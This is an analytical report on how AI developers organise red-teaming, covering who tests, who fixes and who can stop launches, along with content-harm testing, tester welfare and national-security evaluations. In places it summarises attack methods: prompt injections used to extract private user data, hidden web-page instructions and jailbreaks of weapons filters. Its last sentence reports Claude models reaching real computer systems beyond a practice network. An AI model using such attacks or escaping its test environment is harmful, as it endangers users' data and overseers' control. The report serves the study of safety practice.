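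Everything in the institute's test was simulated, and Astra often considered that it might be, so the 12% rate may not carry over to real systems. But OpenAI's result of zero depended on the situation the company had chosen to test. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a warning to the card that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, had access to several versions of Astra, which let it study both the model's abilities and what users could get the model to do. It measured the abilities with the production filters switched off, and for some tasks it used a version trained not to refuse. It then checked a protected version, which refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused only 66.2% of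 the harmful requests but allowed 99% of the harmless ones.

#### What remains private

Ahmad and colleagues list details that a developer might publish about a campaign: which versions people tested and when, the categories of risk, the testers' backgrounds and examples that influenced decisions. OpenAI publishes much of this for the organisations it names. It does not name the four private red-teaming organisations or say which attacks they tried.

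OpenAI has a sound reason to withhold some of this information. It describes the card's section on safeguards as a public summary of an internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. The company's leaders relied on the full report when they approved the launch. Anthropic released nearly all of the attacks from its 2022 experiment, but an attack on a research chatbot is less dangerous to publish than one on a model that can break into well-defended computer systems.

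That reason does not apply to the number of testers or the hours they worked, which would be little use to an attacker. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours on one of its campaigns. With a similar figure for Astra, readers could at least judge how much effort the four organisations had put into the testing, which found nothing.

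## Which unit inside a developer owns red-teaming

The outside testers who attacked GPT-6 Astra depended on OpenAI for their access and for any action on what they found. A company's own red-teamers also depend on their employer, and their department affects how much they can do. The most important powers are starting a test, seeing the results, paying for the fix and stopping the launch.

Suppose the team that built the library's detective-novel chatbot also red-teams it. The team can start as soon as the first version runs, and it sees every result. But it pays for repairs from its own budget and has promised the library director a launch date, so it has a reason to test lightly or to call a spoiler minor. A separate security office wouldn't have that reason, but it might hear about the chatbot only a week before launch, when a serious repair would take a month. In either case, someone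 who neither built nor tested the chatbot may decide whether to postpone the launch.

### How Microsoft's AI Red Team grew out of security

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed Microsoft's AI Red Team in 2018 from cybersecurity experts, as Microsoft did for its other products. Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi led researchers from across the company in studies of "responsible AI", Microsoft's label for work on harms such as bias and offensive content.

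*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the work of Microsoft's red team changed. The team began by looking for ordinary software flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning systems, and in 2021 it still worked mainly on application security, meaning flaws in the software around a model. As Microsoft added chatbots to its products, starting with Bing Chat in February 2023, the team increasingly looked for content harms as well. By October 2024 it had run over 80 red-teaming operations on more than 100 products.

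Looking for content harms made the team rely more on other people's judgement. Engineers can usually reproduce a security flaw and agree on how serious it is, but a harmful reply may appear only occasionally, and people may disagree about whether it is harmful. When the team tested an image generator for gender bias, a single picture of a male boss with a female secretary would have proved very little, so the team sent each scene description 50 times, without specifying anyone's gender, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

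Microsoft's red team defines its categories of harm with the Office of Responsible AI, which oversees the company's rules on AI. The red team is also working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. Other Microsoft teams run the standard safety benchmarks.

### Who gets the independent testers

In 2023 Microsoft promised that all its high-risk AI systems would be independently red-teamed before deployment. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) explains how the company divides the work. The AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, red-teams the models and products that Microsoft has designated high-risk. Other product teams generally red-team their own products, and Microsoft reviews their work when it assesses whether a product is ready to launch.

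A product's risk rating therefore largely determines whether anyone independent attacks it. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software directs them to the matching set of requirements. Microsoft has added quality checks to this process, which are needed because the people answering may also want to launch the product, and a wrong answer could keep it away from the specialists.

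Microsoft's AI Red Team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, which the company describes as a 1.5-fold increase on the year before. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features, or roughly 25 for every red-team operation. This ratio doesn't show what share of releases the team tested, because the two periods overlap by only six months, one operation can cover several products, and many of the releases were probably small features. Even so, product teams must be doing much of the pre-launch red-teaming.

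Microsoft appears to concentrate its central review and red-teaming on the models whose flaws could reach the most products. According to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, pre-deployment review and red-teaming covered every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which customers rent OpenAI's models, and every release of Microsoft's own Phi models.

Central and product teams share the work of red-teaming some products. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings. Because it can act on its own, it triggered a "Sensitive Use" review, which the Office of Responsible AI runs for products that could seriously affect someone's safety, rights or opportunities. The reviewers worked with the AI Red Team to identify the main risks, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. The Cowork team then tested for those risks and added safeguards,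 such as asking the user's permission before sending anything. Microsoft reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance", but gives neither the scores nor the product it used for comparison.

### Who sees the findings

Microsoft is building internal software that puts red-team results alongside risk assessments and incident reports, so that product, governance and leadership teams can all follow them. This makes it harder for a product team to keep an awkward finding to itself, and less likely that the finding will get lost among hundreds of other tasks.

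These teams sit under a Responsible AI Council led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The council meets every quarter and includes corporate vice-presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. They have the authority to make people act, but some of them are also responsible for products that a red team may have criticised. Microsoft's responsible-AI leaders also brief a committee of the board, which is less tied to sales targets but also much less familiar with the details of any test.

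### Finding faults without fixing them

The AI Red Team's job is only to identify risks. Product teams have the staff and money to develop the fixes. In an example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, the red team found that an outdated component in an AI video-processing application would let an attacker upload a specially made video file and possibly reach private parts of the system. The group running the service updated the component and cut it off from the rest of the network.

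Separating testing from repair has advantages. Testers who don't have to fix the faults they find have no reason to play them down to save themselves work. The service's own engineers know how it fits together, so they are less likely to break something else when they fix a fault. A small group of specialists can also move on to the next product instead of spending months repairing the last one.

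Separating the red team from the product team also has drawbacks. The product team may fix the exact attack in the report but leave open a slightly different one that the red-teamer would have tried next. The testers also don't have to deal with the effects of their recommendations. They can easily ask for a stricter filter, but the product team has to answer the customers whose harmless requests it blocks.

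Bullwinkel and colleagues recognise part of this problem and suggest that "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders continually work together, may do more to make attacks expensive than a single round of red-teaming. Microsoft ran repeated rounds of attack and repair when it developed its Phi-3 models. A red team can therefore leave the repairs to others and still return to attack the repaired model.

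Red teams also report some faults to product teams that can't fix them. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted material, such as a stranger's email, could produce any output. A team building an email assistant can reduce the damage by limiting what the model can access, but it can't remove the weakness from the model. If the model belongs to another company, the team can't retrain it either.

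### Who can stop a launch at Microsoft?

Microsoft's *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly* describes a central process for evaluating and approving releases. Reviewers check what a product team has done to find, measure and reduce risks, and consider information from red-teaming, threat modelling and other tests. The red team's findings therefore inform a decision that others make. It is unclear whether the red team can block a launch by itself.

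Microsoft has made a firmer promise for its most capable models. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), it will pause development and deployment if it identifies a serious risk and cannot reduce it sufficiently. The framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and models that can work autonomously at an expert's level. Staff work out how each of these risks could lead to harm and use the results to guide red-teaming. The promise binds the company as a whole but does not give its testers a veto.

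Microsoft has also shared this kind of decision with OpenAI. In 2021 the two companies set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board and agreed on the capability levels that would trigger a pre-release review. Microsoft says the board reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. This made sense for a model that one company built and the other used in its products, because fixing a fault could require work from both.

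Microsoft's red team is independent of the people it tests, like the US Navy programme that the Defense Science Board admired. But at Microsoft, the people who can order corrections also have to weigh the commercial cost of delay.

### Google and Anthropic divide the work differently

Google divides red-teaming among three units. Its AI Red Team belongs to the security organisation and works closely with the company's traditional red team. A separate group in trust and safety tests for abusive content, and researchers at Google DeepMind study new attacks. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) explains that the AI Red Team draws on what the other two units learn.

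Google's red team has few constraints on its choice of targets, according to Fabian, Google's director of red teaming, as long as Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages them. Its rules forbid bribing, threatening or coercing anyone. The testers never use real customer data in their exercises and attack artificial accounts they create themselves. They log everything they do in detail so that the defenders can tell an exercise from a real attack and later check what they missed.

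This gives Google's team considerable freedom to start a test. The team reports to "relevant stakeholders and teams" on how each attack unfolded, and these reports inform development and security spending. Fabian and Rosenblatt do not explain who must pay for a fix or who can hold back a product until it is ready.

Separating security from content also creates a practical problem. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and gets a model to produce abusive material, the incident falls within both teams' responsibilities. Fabian and Rosenblatt, like Sinha and colleagues, want AI and security specialists to work together because attackers ignore such boundaries. The same reasoning supports working closely with the content team.

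Anthropic has put its best-known red team, the Frontier Red Team, in a unit whose main audience is outside the company. The team tests what advanced models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Logan Graham has led it since November 2022, and Graham's CV describes a team of 15 researchers and dozens of outside contractors. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* reported on 11 March 2026 that Anthropic was moving the team into a new Anthropic Institute.

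Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, leads the institute as the company's head of public benefit. The institute began with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. The red team now sits alongside groups that study how people use AI and how it affects the economy. Anthropic says the institute aims "to tell the world what we're learning" and to help people outside the company deal with the risks. In July 2026 Graham was publicly calling for safety standards across the industry (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*).

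This position helps the Frontier Red Team reach governments and the public, and separates it from managers with a product to sell. But it could also distance the team from the people preparing a launch, a danger the Defense Science Board warned about. Anthropic's announcement does not say whether the team's role in launch decisions changed.

Anthropic's safety plans put work on preventing misuse of its products under a separate heading, Safeguards, alongside security, alignment and policy. The company acknowledges that many of its goals will need people to coordinate "across reporting lines". One goal was to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marks that goal as completed on 6 October 2026. Red-teaming at Anthropic therefore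 includes both measuring what a model can do and attacking the barriers meant to stop people from using those abilities. A weak barrier matters more when the model behind it is dangerous, so the people doing these two jobs need each other's results.

The power to stop a launch sits above the red-teaming unit. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi reads Anthropic's current safety policy as giving vetoes over major advances to top executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. He also stresses that Anthropic can change the policy at any time.

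OpenAI's leaders approved the launch of Astra. David Robinson, who led the writing of the public safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, has since resigned. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argues that AI companies aren't being nearly careful enough and that new rules will not suffice without a change of culture.

Anthropic has had a similar departure. Mrinank Sharma, the head of its Safeguards Research Team, wrote on leaving that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. Colleagues who stayed may see things differently, but both men held senior safety jobs, and their complaints are a reason to doubt that a good organisation chart is enough.

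The table shows where each developer places its red-teaming and who decides on launches.

| Developer | Who tests, and where they work | Date | Who can stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Independent AI Red Team for high-risk products; product teams for most others | April 2025 | Central reviewers assess releases; unclear whether the red team has a veto |
| Google | AI Red Team in security; content testers in trust and safety; attack researchers at Google DeepMind | March 2026 | Not stated by Fabian and Rosenblatt |
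| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team in the Anthropic Institute; Safeguards listed separately | March 2026 | Top executives, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust for major advances, as thezvi reads the policy |
| OpenAI | Reporting line not checked | September 2026 | Company leaders approved Astra |
| Meta | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

### A central team or testers in every product team?

The main arguments for a central team are its independence and the scarcity of skilled testers. Few people can combine attacks on a model with attacks on the software around it. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompt injections to discover a system's internal functions, got the model to write a script that ran them, and then extracted private user data. A product team that launches one chatbot a year would struggle to keep someone with those skills busy. A central team can also recognise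 the same weakness in several products. Microsoft found that centralising its release reviews made it easier to spot vulnerabilities across its whole range.

One obvious drawback of a central red team is that products have to wait to be tested. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fully manual testing had become impractical as the number of products, and of things to test in each one, grew. They built PyRIT, a free tool that automates parts of an attack, and product teams use it too. Shared tools let many teams run known attacks, but they are less useful for deciding what could go wrong in an unfamiliar product.

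A central group is also easy to reorganise. Mackie (2023) reported in *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* that Microsoft had dissolved its Ethics and Society team, letting seven people go and moving most of the others elsewhere in the company. Natasha Crampton, who heads responsible AI at Microsoft, defended the decision as a way to get its practices adopted across the company. Ethics and Society was not a red team, but a central red team could lose its independence in the same way.

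Testers in a product team can start earlier and learn more about how people will use the product. Microsoft's image-model team first attacked MAI-Image-1 without any filters, then switched the filters on and attacked it again. The team found that a request for people jumping on a trampoline could produce pictures of children, even though the request didn't mention them. To reduce the risk of worrying images, it made the filter stricter and accepted that some harmless pictures would be blocked. The same people found the problem, chose the fix and dealt with its effects, so they didn't have to wait for another team to act on a report.

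The team behind Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, involved more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries in judging the product's answers and ran its own red-teaming exercises. A central team can also hire doctors, and Microsoft's has used outside specialists when it couldn't judge an answer itself. But a central team would find it hard to give every product that much attention.

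Embedded testers work beside the people whose launch they might delay, and often for the same manager. Both cases come from Microsoft's own report, and the company had good reason to choose successes. The report gives the number of operations and reviews, but comparing the two arrangements would require the number of serious faults each group found and missed.

Microsoft's mix of specialist and product-team testing looks sensible, provided that it sends the right products to the specialists. The company could test this by having its AI Red Team attack a random sample of the products rated lower-risk after the product teams had finished their own testing. If the specialists kept finding serious faults, either the ratings or the product teams' testing would need to change. To run these checks, the AI Red Team would need enough staff and some of the freedom to choose targets that Google gives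 its own AI Red Team.

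## Content-harm testing as trust-and-safety work

At Google, the people who test chatbots for abusive content work in trust and safety, which also fights spam and account theft. The arrangement makes sense because the work is more like running a platform than an experiment. Someone writes a policy defining violations, testers try to make the chatbot commit one, and graders label its replies. The results go to people who can change the policy, the product or a user's access.

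Suppose the library's policy for its detective-novel chatbot forbids naming the murderer. A tester takes on a *persona*, an invented user with a goal and a way of talking, such as an impatient reader who claims to have finished the book. If the claim gets the chatbot to name the murderer, the product team needs to fix the fault. If two graders disagree about whether a hint breaks the rule, the policy team needs to rewrite the rule. If real readers are already using the trick, the enforcement team needs to look for it in live accounts.

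A written policy lets graders who have never met apply the same standard. Anthropic's crowdworkers had no such standard in 2022.

### The test sets Google's researchers built

Google's researchers learned the value of a written policy from their early tests. *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Meier-Hellstern, 2023) describes the work of BRAIDS, a team that built tools for finding ethical and safety risks in generative AI so that other Google teams could reduce them. At first, people rated every reply, which was slow, and the ratings were inconsistent because Google lacked standard safety definitions. The researchers then wrote rating guidelines that followed company policy. They also began using language models as graders and passed complex or ambiguous cases to people.

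The attacks changed in a similar way. The team first wrote them by hand, but by November 2023 it had a central store of prompts matched to Google's policies and products, and used language models to write more. The researchers checked each set for variety in style and for coverage of different societies and cultures. They wanted explicit attacks, which clearly ask for something unsafe, and implicit ones, in which an innocent question gets a harmful answer. For example, a question about dieting might get an answer that recommends dangerously little food.

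Meier-Hellstern also reported that raters from different backgrounds disagreed in consistent ways about what was safe, sometimes with the experts whose labels normally count as correct. Her colleagues published a dataset, DICES, that keeps those differences instead of averaging them. The new guidelines make raters agree more often, but some of the lost disagreement may have been useful, as when one rater recognises an insult that the others have never heard.

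### The Content Adversarial Red Team

Google's trust-and-safety department later advertised jobs in its Content Adversarial Red Team (CART). In an undated notice, Google called it "a new team" that would use "unstructured persona-based adversarial testing" to find "unknown unknowns" in its main generative AI products. The products listed, including Gemini and the Search Generative Experience, suggest a date of about 2024.

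According to the advertised duties, an analyst would watch the open web and specialised sources for new kinds of abuse and try them on Google's products. The analyst would also help write playbooks of personas for the team, then label the harms found and group them by type. CART would work alongside the product, policy and enforcement teams.

In one job notice, Google asked for five years of data analysis and experience fighting abuse on online platforms. In another, for a *Content Adversarial Red Team Analyst, Trust and Safety*, its preferred skills included several languages and knowledge of content-moderation policy. Neither job required more education than a bachelor's degree, and equivalent experience could replace the degree. These are qualifications for operations work, although the analysts would have considerable freedom in choosing their attacks.

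Two years later, Google's *Manager, Content Adversarial Red Team* (2026), posted on 28 May, advertised for someone to lead the team's US staff. CART was now supporting the company's "more critical, high-profile GenAI launches", and its work covered harmful interactions with agents and "neutrality issues" as well as harmful content. The new manager would gather requirements from executives and other teams, and check that product teams could act on the results. Both duties make the findings more likely to lead to fixes. They could also leave less time to look for problems that no executive has thought to ask about, which Google had given as its reason for creating the team.

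### Did trust and safety replace the researchers?

The job duties suggest that Google added CART to supplement the researchers' work. BRAIDS built large test sets that other teams could reuse, while CART's analysts would improvise. Google told applicants they would look for threats "not captured by traditional testing methods", which implies that someone was still running the traditional tests.

However, the two teams' jobs overlapped. Meier-Hellstern had also written about finding "unknown unknowns" with help from outside groups, such as the Equitable AI Research Round Table, and from a public challenge called Adversarial Nibbler. CART's analysts would develop repeatable processes and write scripts to generate prompts, much as the researchers had. CART could therefore have taken over some of BRAIDS's work without Google announcing it.

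Job notices can't settle the question, because they show what Google wanted to hire people for but not how many it hired, what they found or which team a product manager calls before a launch. None of the three notices mentions BRAIDS. Google also may not check the wording closely, since its analyst notice at one point expands CART as "Communication Access Real-time Translation", which is a live-captioning service.

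The notices support the narrower conclusion that by 2026, red-teaming for content harm was an established job in Google's trust-and-safety department, with its own manager and a role in important launches. Google DeepMind still has researchers studying new attacks, but that doesn't show what happened to BRAIDS.

### Anthropic's policy vulnerability testing

Anthropic relies more openly on outside specialists. Its Safeguards team writes and enforces the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude, and also tests the model. In *policy vulnerability testing*, the team and outside experts identify areas of concern, put difficult prompts to the model and judge the replies against the policy. In 2024 Anthropic named Thorn as its partner on child safety, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on elections, and the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism on radicalisation.

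The experts begin with a detailed description of a threat and probe the model freely. As they learn what works, they standardise their prompts, and a language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations. Anthropic had taken its election testing through all these steps by June 2024.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one result of that work. Before the 2024 US election, the company and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined when Claude might give outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner that directed people with election questions to sources such as TurboVote. The banner was a sensible fix because a model's training data can't include a polling place change made after training ended.

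In July 2026, Anthropic still listed policy vulnerability testing among the Safeguards team's practices. That month, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described how the company now tests long conversations. Anthropic's own policy experts write a persona with objectives and tactics, and an older Claude model plays the part. Other tests use single messages covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 96.34% of the harmful messages without a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses in its Claude app, the figure was 98.54%.

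Long conversations exposed more trouble, as the card's results for two sensitive subjects show.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Without a system prompt | In the Claude app |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety: harmless replies to single harmful messages | 100% | 100% |
| Child safety: long conversations handled appropriately | 86% (± 4) | 99% (± 2) |
| Suicide and self-harm: harmless replies to single risky messages | 99.28% | 100% |
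| Suicide and self-harm: long conversations handled appropriately | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because one bad reply can fail a whole conversation and each subject has its own grading rules. All the figures also exclude the monitoring that Anthropic runs on its live service. Still, a company that tested only single messages about self-harm would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

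The app did better largely because its system prompt contains safety instructions. Anthropic had dealt with weaknesses in Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the same subjects mainly by updating that prompt while it worked on the training of later models. Changing a prompt is quick, but it doesn't protect people who use Claude through another company's product. Anthropic encourages those companies to add comparable safeguards if their users may include children or people with bad intentions.

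### What abuse specialists know

Trust-and-safety staff have seen how people try to get around rules. Anthropic's Safeguards team includes threat-intelligence staff, who look for unusual spikes in account activity and watch social media and hacker forums. They can tell testers which tricks are already in use.

Trust-and-safety experience helps most with abuse that looks harmless in small amounts. Spam is one example, because a grader who reads one polite marketing email at a time might pass them all. Before releasing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. It built new ways to detect this and gave itself the option of switching the tool off for suspicious accounts.

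Trust-and-safety departments also appear to be strong in languages. Google says its department fights abuse in more than 40. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that most of its red-teaming was in English and from a US perspective, though it had also worked with the Singapore government's media authority on tests in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay on locally relevant topics. The single-message tests of Opus 5 cover Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, which is an improvement but leaves out Spanish. Translating tests is also easier than adapting them to a place, and a list of American insults translated into Arabic would miss most of the hateful language that people use in Cairo.

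Enforcement data has a more basic limit, because it records only abuse that somebody noticed. It is probably a good guide to new versions of old scams but a poor guide to abuse that was impossible before chatbots.

### Harms that no policy names yet

A grader who applies a policy strictly can report only what the policy forbids. If a reader asks the library's chatbot which characters return in the sequel, it might list every suspect except one. This gives away the ending, but the grader marks the reply as safe because it doesn't name the murderer. Larger test sets won't help if every prompt comes from the same policy. BRAIDS, for instance, measured the quality of a set partly by how closely it matched Google's rules.

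A tester playing a reader would probably notice the spoiler. That helps only if the tester can report a harm that fits no existing category and someone is willing to add a new one. Anthropic says the findings of its policy vulnerability tests directly shape its policies, training and detection systems.

Reading whole conversations also helps. Anthropic's policy experts read the Opus 5 transcripts and found that the model sometimes explained a refusal in so much detail that the explanation could help with the refused request. In one case it declined to assist with coordinated fake posts on social media, but said enough to help the user anticipate how platforms detect them. The experts also welcomed a drop in replies that told people discussing suicide that Claude would always be there for them. A test for dangerous instructions would pass such promises, because they don't usually help anyone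 to self-harm. Anthropic was concerned that they are not quite honest and may make people less likely to seek help elsewhere.

The policy also reflects the values of the people who wrote it. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) compare red-teaming with the early years of social media, when platforms relied on their own employees to decide what was harmful. One informal rule was "Feel bad? Take it down". The employees often underestimated harms to women, to marginalised racial and ethnic groups and to people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. Gillespie and colleagues fear that AI companies will repeat the mistake, because they too make these judgements in private and rarely explain how they reach them.

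The comparison fits 2022 better than 2026. Google and Anthropic now have written policies and consult outside groups, which goes well beyond gut feeling. But the companies still choose whom to consult and make the final decisions on the policy. Gillespie and colleagues also see a danger in the obvious remedy of recruiting more testers from affected groups. A company that asks people to relive their mistreatment to improve a product may be exploiting them.

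### Why playing an abuser may be different

Red-teamers have to help make abusive material, while content moderators view what other people have made. Gillespie and colleagues describe testers who adopt the persona of a harasser or a sex trafficker, invent a plan for that person and judge how harmful the results are. Some first have to study how such people talk. A tester may also play someone vulnerable, such as a person with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice.

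In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this "interactional labor" and argue that it may cause a different kind of harm than viewing abuse does. A moderator can blame whoever posted a picture, but a tester who persuades a model to write racist propaganda may feel guilt or shame for having thought of the words. Psychologists use the term *moral injury* for the distress that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest beliefs.

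Pendse and colleagues base their case on several parallels. In studies of US veterans, those who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than those who had not, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had experienced. Testers don't hurt anyone, so Pendse and colleagues also cite a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman when she answered questions wrongly. Participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. Their response was weaker when she communicated only by text, but still above their resting level.

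The text version is the closest match to a chatbot and makes the argument plausible, but it measured stress during an experiment, not lasting illness. Pendse and colleagues also cite interviews by Zhang and colleagues in which red-teamers described nightmares, intrusive thoughts and guilt, and in which those who were better at the job felt worse about themselves. Interviews can show that some testers suffer in this way but not how many, which Pendse and colleagues did not measure either.

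Anthropic's 2022 survey doesn't settle the question because it covered reviewers and not attackers. A useful study would survey people who play abusers and people who only grade the results, both before they start and some months later.

### Protections for testers

Pendse and colleagues look for ways to protect red-teamers in four professions that share part of their job: actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. Actors use *de-roling*, a routine for leaving a character behind after a performance. A red-teamer could do this by keeping separate computer profiles for attacks and ordinary work, and by thinking of the malicious user as a separate person. Actors also *debrief*, talking with colleagues about how a role felt. Many testers work remotely, so they would need an online place to do this, preferably one their employer doesn't run.

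Pendse and colleagues borrow from photographers the idea of treating disturbing material like radiation, where the dose matters. Testers would learn their own warning signs, such as drinking more, missing deadlines or losing faith in the work, and cut their exposure when the signs appear. Moderators often shrink images and mute the sound, but muting won't work for someone testing a model that talks.

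Pendse and colleagues suggest that employers offer varied assignments, paid peer supporters who have done the job themselves, and counselling that is clearly separate from management. A study of moderators found that those who talked to colleagues were less distressed, as were those whose employer made mental-health services available. Distress did not differ significantly between moderators who used the services and those who didn't. The most distressed people may be the most likely to seek therapy, so this finding doesn't show that therapy fails. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a helpline is enough. Gillespie and colleagues warn organisers of red-teaming events not to treat an unused therapist as proof that nobody needed one.

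Another suggestion is to tell testers which safety features came from their work. This is harder when a red team hands over its report and moves to the next product, as Microsoft's does. It would still take little effort, since product teams already know what they changed.

Automation could reduce the number of people exposed, but both research teams, which share one author, doubt it will solve the problem. Pendse and colleagues expect programs to handle the familiar attacks, leaving people with stranger and more disturbing ones. Gillespie and colleagues worry that companies will spend less on the welfare of the remaining testers, because fewer people will remember they are there.

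### Employees and contractors

These protections depend heavily on who employs the tester. Google offered CART analysts in the United States a base salary of $110,000 to $157,000 with benefits, and offered the manager $219,000 to $305,000. The manager's job notice lists exposure to "graphic, controversial, or upsetting content" among the responsibilities. Employees like these have job security and usually health insurance, although Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may not be free to refuse an assignment.

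Contractors often have much less support. Gillespie and colleagues describe companies moving red-teaming to outside data-work firms, often overseas, where workers have fewer protections and little prospect of promotion. They call this labour invisible partly because people talk about "red-teaming" as something that happens to a model and forget the workers who do it. Non-disclosure agreements also discourage workers from describing their conditions. Pendse and colleagues mention one content moderator who could pay for a psychiatrist only by turning to the company's permanent staff for help with the cost. The researchers propose an organisation like SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, which could bargain for recovery time and help contractors get health insurance.

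Anthropic still uses crowdworkers for adversarial testing. It says it hires them through data-work platforms, and only through those that share its belief in fair pay and commit to safe workplaces. It also requires its suppliers to follow rules on labour and human rights and to apply equivalent standards to their own suppliers. The detailed standards for crowdworkers' wellness are in its procurement contracts, and the Opus 5 card gives no pay rates, so a reader of the card can't tell whether someone who spends the day playing an abuser gets paid time to recover.

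## National-security red-teaming

Content testers judge a chatbot's reply against a written policy. This works poorly for national-security red-teaming, where the worry is that a reply could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A reply can break the weapons policy without telling an attacker more than a textbook would, or supply the one step the attacker was missing while reading like ordinary coursework.

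The important measure is uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without it. Suppose 100 readers try to identify the murderer in a detective novel using the web, and 40 succeed. Another 100 readers use both the web and the library's chatbot, and 50 succeed. The chatbot's uplift is 10 percentage points, or 1.25-fold. Counting spoilers in the chatbot's replies would not measure this uplift, because many readers could have found the ending in a review.

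### Why the work separated from content testing

Few people can judge a model's replies on national-security topics. A grader can apply a policy on insults with some practice, but it takes an experienced biologist to tell whether a laboratory protocol would work. Replies about nuclear weapons are even harder to judge, because governments classify much of the relevant knowledge. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* explains that a private company acting alone would struggle to assess the nuclear risk.

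Developers also can't publish everything they find. Anthropic released most of the attacks from its 2022 experiment, but its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document. It leaves out company secrets, unfinished analyses and information that could help attackers, so outsiders can't check all of the evidence for its conclusion.

A bad score on a content test usually leads to a new filter or a change to the system prompt, but a national-security result can place a model above a threshold in the developer's safety framework. The framework then requires stronger protection for the whole model. The 2025 report argued that Anthropic's safeguards met the standard its framework set for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities.

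A developer may apply the stronger standard before anyone has proved that the danger is real. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that existing tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating the precautions, because the tests showed that the risk was plausible and could not establish much more.

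### Anthropic's method of 2023

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a method for national-security red-teaming that the company first tried on biology. It asked specialists with decades of experience to write a *threat model*, which specified what information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent the language model's answers would have to be. One alarming reply seldom matters, because an attacker usually needs many correct pieces of information in a row.

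The specialists then probed the model. Anthropic expected this to take more than 100 hours in any field, partly because a biologist has to learn how to question a model and get past its refusals. In the biology project, the specialists used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement that protected the public product. Anthropic next turned their findings into automated tests it could rerun on later models. Finally, it looked for safeguards that would reduce the danger.

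Over six months, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts. They found that the models of the time could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, rarely in most of the areas studied but more often in others. Larger models were more capable. Anthropic judged that the help a malicious user could get from the models was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and warned that without safeguards the danger could become real within two to three years.

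It also reported that simple changes in training made harmful answers less common, and that filters made it harder to collect a chain of expert-level answers. It had already added both to its public model.

The post gives no scores, so readers can't tell how often "sometimes" was or how much the filters helped. The 150 hours amount to less than four weeks of full-time work for one person, which is enough to find worrying answers but not to establish what a determined group could do with them. Anthropic named the missing experiment, which would measure how much faster people could work towards harm with a language model than with a search engine.

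### What the Frontier Red Team does now

The Frontier Red Team, now part of the Anthropic Institute, publishes its research on a blog about what advanced models mean for national security. The 2025 posts listed there cover much more than biology. The team entered Claude in cybersecurity competitions designed mainly for people, and Claude often finished in the top 25% but trailed the best teams on the hardest challenges. In another experiment, language models with no special training in security carried out multistage attacks on practice networks of dozens of computers after researchers gave them a suitable set of tools.

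Cyber tests are easier to automate than biology tests. A model can attempt the whole attack on a practice network, and a program can check whether the model got in. The developer doesn't have to recruit volunteers or equip a laboratory, so it can repeat the test on every version of the model. But the practice network has to be properly sealed off, as Anthropic learned in 2026 when Claude models gained access to real computer systems.

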